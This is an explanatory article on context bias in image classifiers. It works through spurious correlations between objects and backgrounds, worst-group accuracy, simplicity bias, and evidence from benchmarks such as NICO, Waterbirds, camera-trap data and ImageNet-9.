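# Context bias in image classifiers and the NICO benchmark

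## What does it mean for a dog classifier to depend on context?

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and outputs a label for what it shows. Suppose someone trains one to tell dogs from cats, using dog photographs taken mostly in winter, so that most of the dogs are standing on snow. The classifier does well on new winter photographs, but it labels a dog on a city street "cat", even though the dog is large, sharp and in the middle of the frame. The dog looks like any other dog and only the surroundings have changed, so the classifier must have been relying on the surroundings.

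A classifier's reliance on context is called context bias, and it also occurs in medical imaging. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) describes a pneumonia detector that worked poorly when moved between hospitals because it had learned to identify the hospital an X-ray came from.

### From pixels to a name

A classifier receives nothing but numbers. He, Shen and Cui (2019), in *Towards Non-I.I.D. Image Classification*, trained a small network on ten kinds of animal. Each photograph enters it as a grid of 64 by 64 pixels with three colour values apiece, which makes 12,288 numbers. Layers of arithmetic boil these down to a much shorter list, the features, and the last layer converts the features into ten scores that add up to one, a score per animal. The highest score decides the answer. (People sometimes call such a program a "dog detector". In computer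 vision a detector usually means a system that draws a box around each object. The dog detector in this example only names the dog.)

Training starts from photographs that already carry the right name, or class. The computer runs a photograph through the network, works out a penalty called the loss, which is large when the correct class got a low score, and adjusts the network slightly to shrink it. It repeats this many thousands of times. Plain training, whose formal name is empirical risk minimization (ERM), looks for the classifier $f$ with the smallest average loss on the training set:

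$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a photograph, $y_i$ its class, $\ell$ the loss and $n$ the number of photographs. Every photograph counts equally, so if 900 of 1,000 dog photographs contain snow, nine tenths of the dog terms in the sum come from photographs with snow. The label "dog" applies to the whole picture, and nothing in the formula separates the animal from the ground under it, so the network can use either to predict the class.

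Many classifiers are pretrained, meaning that the network learns from a large general collection of images before it learns from the photographs for the task at hand. This complicates the winter example. A pretrained network may have been trained on thousands of pictures of dogs in streets before it is given a single snowy one, so its success on street pictures would be weak evidence of what it learned from the winter photographs. Yue He and his co-authors trained their network from scratch.

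Researchers test a classifier on photographs they kept out of training and measure its accuracy, the share it labels correctly. They usually shuffle all the photographs and hold some back at random, so the training and test photographs are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning they are random draws from the same source. This is a weak test for the winter classifier, because the test dogs stand on snow about as often as the training dogs did. If the training and test photographs come from sources that differ, the difference is called a distribution shift. Testing the winter classifier on photographs taken in July would introduce one, as would using photographs from another city or another camera.

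### Context, and the link between snow and dogs

Context means whatever accompanies the object in an image and has its own label, separate from the class label. A dog's context can be snow, street or water, but it can also be lying down or running, so context is broader than background.

NICO is a dataset of nearly 25,000 photographs of animals and vehicles. Each photograph has a class label such as "dog" and a context label such as "on snow", so researchers can train a classifier in some contexts and test it in others. *NICO++* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2022) enlarged the dataset to 80 classes and more than 200,000 images, with ten contexts that all the classes share.

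The NICO++ paper calls a context a "domain", and the term domain generalization comes from that usage. It means training on some contexts in order to do well on contexts absent from training, such as training on dogs on snow, grass and beaches, then testing on dogs in streets. Liang and Zou (2022), in *MetaShift*, a collection of everyday photographs sorted by context, distinguish this from a milder shift, in which the same contexts appear in both the training and test sets but in different proportions. For example, nine in ten dogs might be on snow in the training set and five in ten in the test set.

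A spurious correlation is a link between a context and a class that holds in the training data but need not hold elsewhere. Statisticians use "spurious" only for correlation without causation, but *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024), a survey of the field's papers, finds that researchers often judge correlations in other ways. The formal definition in *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) requires the same context to occur with more than one class, but *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) objects to this kind of approach because a spurious correlation can also be perfect.

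The worst case for a dog classifier is a perfect correlation between dogs and their background. If every training dog stands on snow and no training cat does, then "snow" and "dog" pick out the same photographs, and a classifier that detects snow instead of dogs still labels every training photograph correctly.

Context bias is a property of a particular classifier, not of the photographs it was trained on. Even if dogs and snow are correlated in those photographs, the classifier could in principle still recognize dogs by their muzzles and ears.

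### A good average with one bad cell

The table below shows an invented i.i.d. test of the winter classifier on 1,000 photographs, half dogs and half cats, in the same proportions as its training set.

| | On snow | In a street |
|---|---|---|
| **Dogs** | 441 of 450 right (98%) | 15 of 50 right (30%) |
| **Cats** | 40 of 50 right (80%) | 441 of 450 right (98%) |

The classifier gets 937 photographs right, an average accuracy of 93.7%, which sounds fine. Yet it misses seven street dogs in ten. Worst-group accuracy exposes this. A group is one combination of class and context, a cell of the table, and the measure is simply the lowest accuracy in any cell:

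$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g} \, \text{Acc}_g(f)$$

That gives 30%. *HSFM* (2026), a recent paper on training methods, makes raising this minimum its objective.

A rule that ignores the animal and outputs "dog" for snow and "cat" for street would get 900 of the 1,000 photographs right. The classifier's average of 93.7% is only a little better than that, but the average alone doesn't show this. The average also depends on the mix of photographs. With 250 in each cell, the same classifier would drop to 76.5%.

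The proportions are exaggerated, though not absurdly so. NICO has 238 dogs on snow and 87 in streets, compared with 137 cats on snow and 177 in streets. Some researchers create such an imbalance on purpose. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) uses generated pictures in which 90% of companion dogs appear on snow and 90% of working dogs appear in jungle.

Real classifiers produce tables like this one. In a well-known early case, *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues pasted photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto water and land backgrounds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. With standard training, the network's accuracy on test pictures was 97.3% on average but 60.0% in the worst group. It had classified every training picture correctly, including those 56, so neither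 its training accuracy nor its average test accuracy revealed the weakness.

Liang and Zou did something similar with unedited photographs of cats and dogs, where the usual pairings were cats indoors and dogs outdoors. They trained on 1,700 pictures, tested on a balanced set, and varied how many training pictures broke the pattern:

| Unusual pairings in training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
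|---|---|---|
| 12% | 84.0% | 71.5% |
| 6% | 82.3% | 70.1% |
| 1% | 75.9% | 56.2% |

Guessing between two classes gets 50%, so a classifier with the last accuracy figure is close to useless. However, *SwordBench* (2026) left MetaShift out of its benchmark after a manual check of the cat and dog images found many wrong labels, including pictures with no dog or cat. The exact percentages are therefore not very reliable. The downward trend is more reliable because the test set stayed the same while the training mix changed.

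### Helping, misleading, and standing in for the animal

Using context is not a mistake in itself, and people do it constantly. Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019), in *Putting visual object recognition in context*, showed volunteers photographs for a fifth of a second and asked them to type a word for a marked object. When the volunteers could see only the box around the object, they named the smallest objects correctly 14% of the time and the largest 67% of the time. Showing the whole picture multiplied accuracy by 4.7 for the smallest objects but by only 1.1 for the largest.

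A brown speck behind a sled really is more likely to be a dog than a cat, and a classifier that uses the sled is doing something sensible. The trouble in the opening example is that the dog was large and clear, which is where people need the scene least. (They are not immune, though. When the experimenters pasted objects into the wrong kind of scene, the volunteers did worse than with no scene at all.)

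Context misleads when the pairing changes and the classifier's answer changes with it. Another of Liang and Zou's experiments shows how far this can go. The test was always the same 129 photographs of dogs with shelves, and the training cats always came with sofas and beds. Only the training dogs varied:

| Training dogs photographed with | Shelf dogs named correctly |
|---|---|
| Cabinets and beds | 84.4% |
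| Bags and boxes | 60.5% |
| Benches and bikes | 35.7% |
| Boats and surfboards | 24.0% |

Random guessing would get half of the dogs beside shelves right, so the classifier's 24% is much worse than chance. This is probably because it had seen household furniture only with cats, so it classified a dog beside a shelf as a cat. Pictures of dogs beside shelves are among those that *SwordBench* shows to be mislabelled, so the warning about exact figures applies here too. But bad labels in a fixed test set can't by themselves explain a fall of 60 points.

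In the remaining case, the classifier outputs an animal's label because of the context alone, with no animal in the picture. Neuhaus and colleagues searched for this in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers commonly use for training. A bird feeder is visible in about 15% of its hummingbird pictures, and part of one in another 15%. Four different classifiers output "hummingbird" for photographs of feeders with no hummingbird.

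Pictures of bees on feeders are better evidence than pictures of empty feeders that the classifier depends on context. A classifier has to output something, and an empty feeder may have no right answer on its list of labels. But "bee" was on the list, and the classifier still output "hummingbird" for bees on feeders. An ordinary test can easily miss this, because relying on the feeder causes no errors as long as the test pictures with feeders also contain hummingbirds.

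Neuhaus and colleagues call a context cue harmful only when it is enough to trigger the label by itself. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of generated images of dog breeds on six backgrounds, uses the same definition. However, its test swaps the backgrounds and keeps a dog in every picture, so it directly measures how often a changed context misleads the classifier. The definition also seems too narrow, because failing to recognize a dog in the street is a real problem regardless of what the classifier would output for an empty snowfield.

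Madras and Zemel (2021), in *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems*, count both failures. Their "hard positives" show the object in an unusual context, such as a dog in the street, and their "hard negatives" show the usual context without the object, such as snow with no dog.

Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, turn the same division into two numbers for chat models that accept images. They ask a model whether an object is present and compare how often it says yes with and without the usual cue. For dogs and snow the two gaps would be:

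$$P(\text{yes} \mid \text{dog, snow}) - P(\text{yes} \mid \text{dog, no snow})$$

$$P(\text{yes} \mid \text{no dog, snow}) - P(\text{yes} \mid \text{no dog, no snow})$$

The first gap measures how context affects the rate of missed dogs, and the second how it affects the rate of false detections. Llama 3.2, a model that Meta released in 2024, showed both gaps with fire hydrants. It recognized hydrants 96% of the time in street scenes and 83% of the time in unusual places such as a warehouse. When there was no hydrant in the picture, it reported one seven times as often for street scenes as for random pictures.

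NICO can be used to measure how often a change of context misleads a classifier, but not how often snow alone makes it answer "dog". Measuring that requires pictures without the object, and every NICO photograph contains its animal or vehicle.

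## Why does ordinary training teach a classifier to use the background?

### How the pairing gets into photo collections

Ordinary training teaches a classifier to use whatever predicts the class in the training photographs. Dogs and snow appear together in those photographs partly because people walk their dogs in winter and mostly leave their cats at home. People also choose which pictures to publish. Leung, Ho and colleagues (2021) point out in *OOWL500* that people usually upload the pictures they think are good, and that trees appear online from every angle while dogs appear mostly as close-ups of faces.

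Dataset builders then make a selection of their own. Many of them type the name of a class into a search engine and keep the top results, which *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) warns may not represent the class. *FOCUS* (Kattakinda and Feizi, 2022) notes that a search for "ship" is very unlikely to turn up a ship on grass. Some combinations of object and background are rare only because of how the builders named the classes. ImageNet's aeroplane classes are airliners and warplanes, so it has few, if any, images of planes on water, even though seaplanes are not that uncommon.

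Kattakinda and Feizi wanted the unusual combinations, so they searched for them by name and paid people to label the time of day, weather and location in about 21,000 photographs. Some combinations stayed rare anyway. Only 7 of their 2,974 dog photographs show rain. Dogs and cats also still differ in where they appear:

| | Dogs (2,974 photos) | Cats (2,822 photos) |
|---|---|---|
| Indoors | 790 (27%) | 1,344 (48%) |
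| Snow | 298 (10%) | 127 (5%) |
| Street | 372 (13%) | 405 (14%) |
| Night | 56 (2%) | 72 (3%) |

So snow is about twice as common with dogs as with cats, even in a collection that set out to include odd settings. An ordinary collection is probably more lopsided. Kattakinda and Feizi also used classifiers to estimate the settings in ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs, and got about 5% at night and 0.4% in rain. (These are rough figures, since the classifiers agreed with human labellers only 71% to 75% of the time.)

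Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, call a dataset's preference for certain kinds of images selection bias. They distinguish it from capture bias, which arises because photographers tend to take pictures of an object in similar ways. *SNAP* (2025) examined the camera settings stored with image files and found capture bias in all the popular datasets it checked, although only 1% to 6% of images in collections scraped from the general web still had these settings.

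### Two cues, worked through

How much a classifier should rely on a background that correlates with the class depends on its other cues. Suppose that dogs and cats are equally common and that the classifier has two cues. One is the background: 90% of training dogs are on snow, and 90% of training cats are in a street. The other is the animal's shape as the network detects it, which indicates the correct class 85% of the time. Assume also that the cues are independent given the class, so a dog's shape is no easier to recognize on snow than in a street.

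The best way to combine such cues is to add up their log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that a cue is right divided by the chance that it is wrong:

$$\text{background: } \ln\frac{0.90}{0.10} = 2.20 \qquad \text{shape: } \ln\frac{0.85}{0.15} = 1.73$$

A cue that points to "dog" counts as positive and one that points to "cat" as negative. A dog shape on snow scores 1.73 + 2.20 = 3.93, or a 98% probability of "dog". A dog shape in a street scores 1.73 − 2.20, which is negative, so the probability of "dog" is only 39%. The background outweighs the shape whenever the two point to different animals, so this classifier always picks the same label as one that ignores the animal.

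On the training photographs, this is the right policy. In 1,000 of them, the cues conflict 220 times, and the background is right in 135 of those cases. The trouble comes when the pairing changes:

| Test photographs | Both cues, 85% shape cue | Shape only, 85% | Both cues, 95% shape cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as in training | 90% | 85% | 95% |
| Background unrelated to class | 50% | 85% | 95% |
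| Pairing reversed | 10% | 85% | 95% |

The last column shows what happens if the network gets better at recognizing the animal's shape. A shape cue that is right 95% of the time has log-odds of 2.94, which is more than the background's 2.20, so the classifier now follows the shape whenever the two cues conflict, and the background only lowers its confidence. For a dog in a street, the classifier gives "dog" a probability of about 68%, compared with 95% from the shape alone.

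In this case, using the background changes none of the classifier's answers, but it lowers the loss, which is what training minimises. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class. With the 95% shape cue alone, the average loss is 0.199. Adding the background lowers it to 0.119, because the classifier can be more confident on the many photographs where the cues agree.

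Real networks do something close to this addition. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) studied networks trained on Sagawa and colleagues' pictures of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto backgrounds. A network's raw scores for a picture were roughly the sum of its scores for the bird alone and its scores for the background alone.

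### Networks pick up simple cues first

The example assumes the 85%, but a person can tell a clear dog from a cat almost every time, so the shape cue is weak only if the network hasn't learned to extract it. Recognizing a dog in any posture takes a much more complicated calculation than noticing that most of a picture is white. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, make the general point that backgrounds tend to have simple features and often dominate the image.

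Simplicity bias is the tendency of ordinary training to produce networks that rely on simple cues. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, tested for this bias with computer-drawn triangles, squares and ellipses. In the training images, colour, size, shape and orientation all changed together, so any one of them was enough to predict the class perfectly. In the test images, the researchers mixed up the combinations to see which cue each network had used. They tried three quite different types of network, ten times each. All three relied mainly on colour, and two did no better than guessing on any other cue.

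Scimeca and colleagues also measured how big a network had to be to learn each cue on its own. It needed about 1,200 adjustable numbers for colour, 4,600 for size and 17,600 for shape, and 273,000 were not enough for orientation. The networks relied on the cues in nearly the same order. Snow wasn't among the cues tested, but a white background is close to a colour cue, so the result plausibly carries over.

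Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, found a more extreme version. They trained four standard image networks on 50,000 images, each with a handwritten digit stacked on top of a vehicle. One class paired a 0 with a car, and the other paired a 1 with a truck. They then replaced either the digit or the vehicle in each test image with a random one. Randomizing the digits reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, but randomizing the vehicles had no effect on their output, even though a network trained on the vehicles alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

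In that experiment the simple cue was at least as good as the complex one, so Shah and colleagues tested a case where it was worse. They made artificial data, lists of 50 numbers, in which a simple cue was right 95% of the time and each complex cue was always right. Small networks trained on this data relied only on the simple cue and got about 95% on ordinary test examples. When the researchers removed that cue, the same kind of network learned the complex ones and got 100%. In the dog example, a network might likewise rely on a background that is right 95% of the time even if the animal's shape is always right.

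These results come from artificial data, and Shah and colleagues only hypothesize that spurious cues in real photographs are simple. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers used artificial data because there was no general definition of a "feature". They supply one and prove that simplicity bias occurs, but only for networks with a single hidden layer.

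Part of the explanation is speed. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyses a simplified network and proves that it learns the spurious cue faster at the start of training whenever

$$\beta^s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c$$

Here $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the strengths of the spurious cue and the true one, and $\alpha$ is how often the spurious cue matches the class. If 90% of dogs are on snow, the bracket is 0.8, so the snow must be at least 1.25 times as strong a signal as the dog.

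### Why the background matters even when shape is easy

Simplicity bias can't fully explain why classifiers use the background. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) examines the case where the true cue is simple and perfectly reliable, while the background matches the label only most of the time. Classifiers still use the background in this case, even though there seems to be no reason to, and the paper identifies two causes.

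One cause is geometric. Suppose a classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, and training looks for the smallest weights that put every photograph at a safe distance from the boundary between the classes. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that the weights have to grow as the training set grows, probably because a bigger set contains more hard cases, such as a dog curled up with its back to the camera. Sorting 1,000 dogs by shape alone therefore takes large weights. If 900 of them are on snow, the classifier can use smaller weights overall by putting some weight on snow and using shape mainly for the other 100, which include fewer hard cases.

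They turned this into limits on the background's weight, $w_{\text{sp}}$:

$$1 - 2\sqrt{\frac{\lVert w_{\min}\rVert}{\lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert}} \;\le\; w_{\text{sp}} \;\le\; \frac{\lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert}{\lVert w_{\min}\rVert} - 1$$

Here $w_{\min}$ is the size of the shape weights needed for the exceptions alone, and $w_{\text{all}}$ is the size needed for the whole training set. If the two are equal, the upper limit is zero and the classifier ignores the background. If $w_{\min}$ is only 4% of $w_{\text{all}}$, the background's weight is at least 0.6. A dog that only just meets the safe distance has a score of 1, and moving it from snow to a street subtracts twice the background's weight, or at least 1.2. The score becomes negative, so the classifier's answer changes to "cat".

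The other cause is statistical and comes from how training proceeds. At the start, every photograph has about the same loss, so the first adjustments raise the background's weight in proportion to $2p - 1$, where $p$ is the share of photographs in which the background matches the class. Later adjustments would undo this, but they shrink as the loss falls. In the cases that Nagarajan and colleagues analysed, the background's influence relative to shape decreases like $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is the training time. Halving it requires squaring the training time, for example from a thousand steps to a million.

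One experiment isolated the effect of unequal numbers by using two copies of the same images. One copy had an added coloured line that matched the class, and the other had a line that contradicted it. The matching copy was then repeated until it outnumbered the other by ten to one. Repeating images adds no new hard cases, so the geometry stayed the same. But the network trained on the lopsided set still relied more on the line than a network trained on the two equal copies.

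In another experiment, they tinted most of a set of cat and dog photographs blue and a minority green, with no link between tint and animal. When all the test photographs were green, accuracy fell by 20% or more. They trace this to a hidden link between the class and the difference between two colour channels. The result suggests that a context can cause errors just by being rare, even if it is equally rare for every class. That would be a problem for photographs taken at night.

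The mathematical results apply only to idealized tasks and to classifiers that add up weighted features. Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that no single mechanism explains every failure.

### How strong is the bias?

Later work suggests that networks rarely ignore the object as completely as they did in the experiment with digits and vehicles. Kirichenko and colleagues varied how often the waterbirds and landbirds appeared on their usual background in training. They then tested each network on ordinary test pictures and on the same birds against plain grey:

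| Training birds on usual background | Worst group, ordinary pictures | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The last column hardly changes. The networks had learned to recognize the birds in every case, but the background had more influence on their predictions. When Roder and Schweighofer left out the 240 training pictures that broke the pattern, 5% of the total, worst-group accuracy fell from 74.9% to 33.4%, a drop similar to the one in the middle column.

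These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, so they may already have learned features of birds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on networks without pretraining, using stacked images of digits and vehicles. When the digit always matched the class, they also found that the network relied on it entirely. When it matched 95% or 99% of the time, they could recover the vehicle from the network's features almost as well as from those of a network that had never seen the digits. A few exceptions in the training set were enough for the network to learn the harder cue, but it still didn't use that cue properly.

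A spurious cue does less harm when it is only weakly correlated with the class. *Complexity Matters* (2024) found that when the spurious cue matched the class only about 60% of the time, the network relied on it less during training as the network learned the true cue.

The amount of data matters as well. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The total length is the cost of describing the rule, plus a cost for each photograph that the rule predicts badly:

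$$\text{total cost} = L(\text{rule}) + N \times (\text{average excess cost per photograph})$$

With few photographs, a simple rule with some errors gives the shortest total description. Suppose a rule based on the dog's shape takes 5,000 more bits to describe than one based on snow, but saves half a bit per photograph. The shape rule gives a shorter total once there are more than 10,000 photographs.

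Marty and colleagues tested this on coloured handwritten digits, where the colour was easier to learn and the digit's shape was more reliable. Networks relied on colour when the training set was small and on shape when it was large, and the point at which they switched correlated strongly with the prediction across experiments (0.976). With much more data, the networks of Shah and colleagues might also have switched.

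More data does not reliably solve the problem, however. In a second set of experiments, the images also contained small watermarks that were hard to learn but predicted the label better than the digit did. With less data, simplicity bias kept the networks relying on the digit, but with enough data they switched to the watermarks, which would be useless on images from a new source.

*To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) shows that the training procedure also matters. It compares the standard procedure, stochastic gradient descent, with the newer Muon, with which networks learn several cues at a more even pace. The images were digits with one extra pixel that indicated the class in training. The standard procedure did better when the pixel was faint, because the digit was then the dominant cue, and Muon did better when the pixel was bright. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse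 Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, reports a change to training that makes networks extract more information from the vehicle half of the stacked images. The extreme result therefore depends partly on how people train networks.

### What context is good for

Making a classifier ignore the background can lower its accuracy. Suppose a dog is so far away that its shape identifies it correctly only 60% of the time, while the background still matches the class 90% of the time. A classifier that ignores the background gets 60% of such photographs right, and one that uses it gets 90%. The background remains the better guide as long as it matches the class in more than 60% of the photographs.

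The same applies to animals that are dark, blurred or half hidden behind a fence. People also depend on the scene in these cases. In a study by Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman, volunteers gained most from seeing the full picture when the object was tiny. Kattakinda and Feizi object only that classifiers use context indiscriminately, whereas people stop relying on the surroundings once they can see what the object is.

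Ideally, a classifier would give the background less weight when the animal is clearer. A sharp, close dog might have a shape cue that is right 99% of the time, with log-odds of 4.60. Even if the background favored another class, the probability of "dog" would be about 92%. Such a classifier could use snow to identify a distant speck and still recognize a large dog in the street.

Removing the background from the training pictures doesn't produce a classifier that ignores backgrounds. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on birds against plain grey. Its worst-group accuracy was 95.5% on grey pictures but 75.2% on pictures with real backgrounds, hardly better than that of the network trained on the original, unbalanced pictures. It had probably never learned to separate a bird from its surroundings.

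### Why the usual test misses the problem

An i.i.d. test has the same pairing as the training set, so it can favour the wrong classifier. In the two-cue example with the 85% shape cue, the classifier that follows the background scores 90% on such a test, while the shape-only classifier scores 85%. Anyone choosing by this score would pick the classifier that drops to 10% when the pairing reverses. Collecting more test photographs of the same kind doesn't fix this, because it only gives a more precise estimate of accuracy on photographs like those in the training set.

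Worst-group accuracy can reveal the weakness only if someone has labelled the contexts and the test set contains some exceptions to the pairing. Leung and colleagues make this point about viewing angle, arguing that nobody can know whether a classifier fails on pictures of dogs from behind if the test set has none.

A classifier can do much worse on photographs from a new source than on the usual test, which uses photographs from the same source as its training data. Torralba and Efros trained classifiers, much simpler than today's, to find photographs containing cars, using each of six datasets. They scored each classifier by how well it ranked photographs with cars above photographs without them. The average score was 53.4% on the dataset that a classifier was trained on and 27.5% on the other five. The usual test therefore overestimated how well the classifiers would do on photographs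 from elsewhere. But the datasets differed in camera angle and in what counted as a car as well as in background, so we can't tell how much of the drop was due to the background.

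## How do we know that classifiers use the background?

When a classifier does worse on photographs from a new source, the background is only one possible cause. To prove that the background is responsible, an experiment would have to change only the background. This is hard because moving a dog from snow to a street can also change the light on its fur, its size in the picture and its pose.

### A classifier made bad on purpose

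The best-known example involves huskies and wolves. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) hand-picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They ran these through the first few layers of a pretrained network and trained a simple classifier on the output. Early layers mostly respond to edges and patches of colour, so the classifier had little information about whole animals.

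On 60 more photographs, the classifier output "wolf" if there was snow, or anything light at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

Ribeiro and colleagues trained this bad classifier intentionally, to find out whether people would notice the problem, though retellings often leave this out. They used only 20 photographs, with snow in every wolf photograph and no others, so the classifier was almost certain to rely on snow. We therefore can't use the study to estimate how often ordinary training produces such a classifier.

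The test subjects were 27 graduate students who had all taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Each saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers. The classifier got eight right and misidentified a wolf without snow and a husky on snow. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with the parts that most influenced the classifier highlighted, and answered the same questions.

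| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

More than a third of these students trusted a classifier that ignored the animal, even though both of its mistakes suggested that it was using the snow. The students' answers changed a lot after they saw the explanations, but no comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations. Some students might have noticed the snow the second time anyway.

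The explanations came from LIME, a method that the same paper introduced. LIME divides a photograph into patches, makes many copies with different patches hidden, and runs the classifier on each copy. It then looks for a simple sum that predicts the classifier's score for a class:

$$\text{score} \approx w_0 + w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + \dots + w_d z_d$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if patch $i$ is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The patches with the largest weights $w_i$ make up the explanation.

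Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, object to LIME's method of hiding a patch by painting it in its own average colour. The average colour of snow is off-white, so the hidden snow still looks like snow. They tried the husky photograph on a large pretrained network, which labelled it "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83%. The probability was still 77% when they hid all but one patch in average colours, but 9% when they painted the same patches black.

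This is a good reason to distrust LIME's explanation of the photograph, but it doesn't cast much doubt on the claim that the original classifier relied on snow. Sokol and Flach tested a different network from the one with the planted bias. The main evidence about the original classifier is its predictions on the 60 extra photographs, which don't depend on LIME. If snow still looks like snow after LIME hides it, LIME is also more likely to underestimate the importance of snow than to exaggerate it.

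### Cameras in new places

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, studied a failure that nobody had introduced on purpose. They used photographs from camera traps, which biologists fix in one spot. A camera trap takes a picture when something warm or moving passes, so no photographer chooses the shot, and the background hardly changes between pictures from the same camera. The dataset has 57,868 photographs from 20 cameras in the American Southwest, with 15 classes of animal.

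They trained a pretrained network on photographs that ten of the cameras took on even-numbered days. They then tested it on photographs from odd-numbered days at the same places, and on photographs from nine new places. These are the shares it got wrong, leaving out pictures with no animal:

| | Familiar places | New places |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Photograph cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% |

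The error rate more than doubled at new places. The mix of species was similar in both tests, so it probably doesn't explain the increase. Training on four times as many photographs from the same ten places raised accuracy on cropped pictures from new places only from 80.6% to 83.4%.

Cropping the pictures removes most of the background and shrinks the gap between familiar and new places from 22 percentage points to 11. This is consistent with the background causing about half of the gap. But cropping also makes the animal larger in the picture the network receives, which should help at difficult new places regardless of the background.

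The other 11 points could come from the bit of background left inside the box, or from other differences between the cameras. Some cameras used infrared light at night and others used a white flash. They also pointed in different directions, so the animals appeared at different sizes and angles.

The test at familiar places was probably rather easy, too. Beery and colleagues alternated days between training and test photographs, so a coyote photographed for training on Monday may well appear in the test on Tuesday, in similar light. They did this because plants and animals change with the seasons, and they wanted to study only the change of place. This makes the comparison cleaner but may also make the gap larger than it would be if the familiar-place test photographs came from another year.

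The networks could usually find an animal in a new place, but they were much worse at identifying it. Systems that only had to draw a box around each animal scored about 77% at familiar places and 71% at new ones on a standard measure of how well they find objects. When they could use the whole burst of pictures that a camera takes, the difference nearly disappeared.

Later work added other causes of poor accuracy. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, attribute poor accuracy in new regions to changed backgrounds and to species absent from training. Absent species matter less in the 2018 test, because all the cameras were in one region. *WildIng* (2026), which still uses these photographs as a test, lists poor lighting, blur, plants in front of the animal, and animals very close to the camera.

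Researchers in domain generalization mostly use a smaller version of the dataset, which *Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization* (2024) describes as 24,788 photographs from four places, with ten classes. *SWAD* (2021) lists results for plain training on this version. Accuracy at a new place ranged from 35.7% to 56.9% and averaged 46.1%. These results are old, and they can't be compared directly with those of the original study because the training places and classes differ.

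### Animals on swapped backgrounds

Another approach is to cut the subject out of a photograph and paste it onto a different background, which keeps the subject's pose and lighting the same. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues did this in *Noise or Signal* (2020) with ImageNet photographs from nine broad classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Their collection, ImageNet-9, has 450 test photographs per class, in several versions.

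The table below uses a dog photograph as the example to describe each version, but the accuracies cover all nine classes. Both columns are for ResNet-50, a standard image network with 50 layers. One copy was trained on only the nine classes, and the other on all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

| Version of the photograph | Trained on nine classes | Trained on all of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 96.3% | 96.2% |
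| Background only, with a strip of the surroundings repeated over the dog | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| Dog on the background of another dog photograph | 89.9% | 82.3% |
| Dog on the background of a photograph from a random class | 75.6% | 76.3% |

The network trained on nine classes got 43.6% right with the object covered up, compared with 11.1% for guessing, so it had learned to use information about the class in the backgrounds. Some of the 43.6% may come from the covered area, though. A network trained only on objects against plain black still got about 23% on background-only pictures, probably by using the size of the covered area as a clue to the size of the object.

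The background-only test also doesn't show that the background matters when the dog is visible. For that, we need the last two rows. It would be a mistake to compare the last row with the unchanged photographs, because cutting and pasting leaves rough edges, and these lower accuracy by themselves. Pictures with a dog on another dog's background have the same rough edges, so Xiao and colleagues use them as the baseline:

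$$\text{background gap} = 89.9\% - 75.6\% = 14.3 \text{ points}$$

This gap is good evidence of context bias because the objects and the pasting method are the same in both rows, and only the class of the background differs. The network was also trained on ordinary photographs, with no bias deliberately added.

For 87.5% of the objects in the study, at least one background made a classifier output the background's class. This is a worst case, because the researchers could choose from many backgrounds for each object. When the background was random, the network still classified about three quarters of the pictures correctly.

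A classifier needs the background for an estimated 35% or so of the test photographs. These are the photographs it got right when they were unchanged but wrong when the object was pasted onto a random background. The figure is probably too high, because the pasting itself would cause some of those errors.

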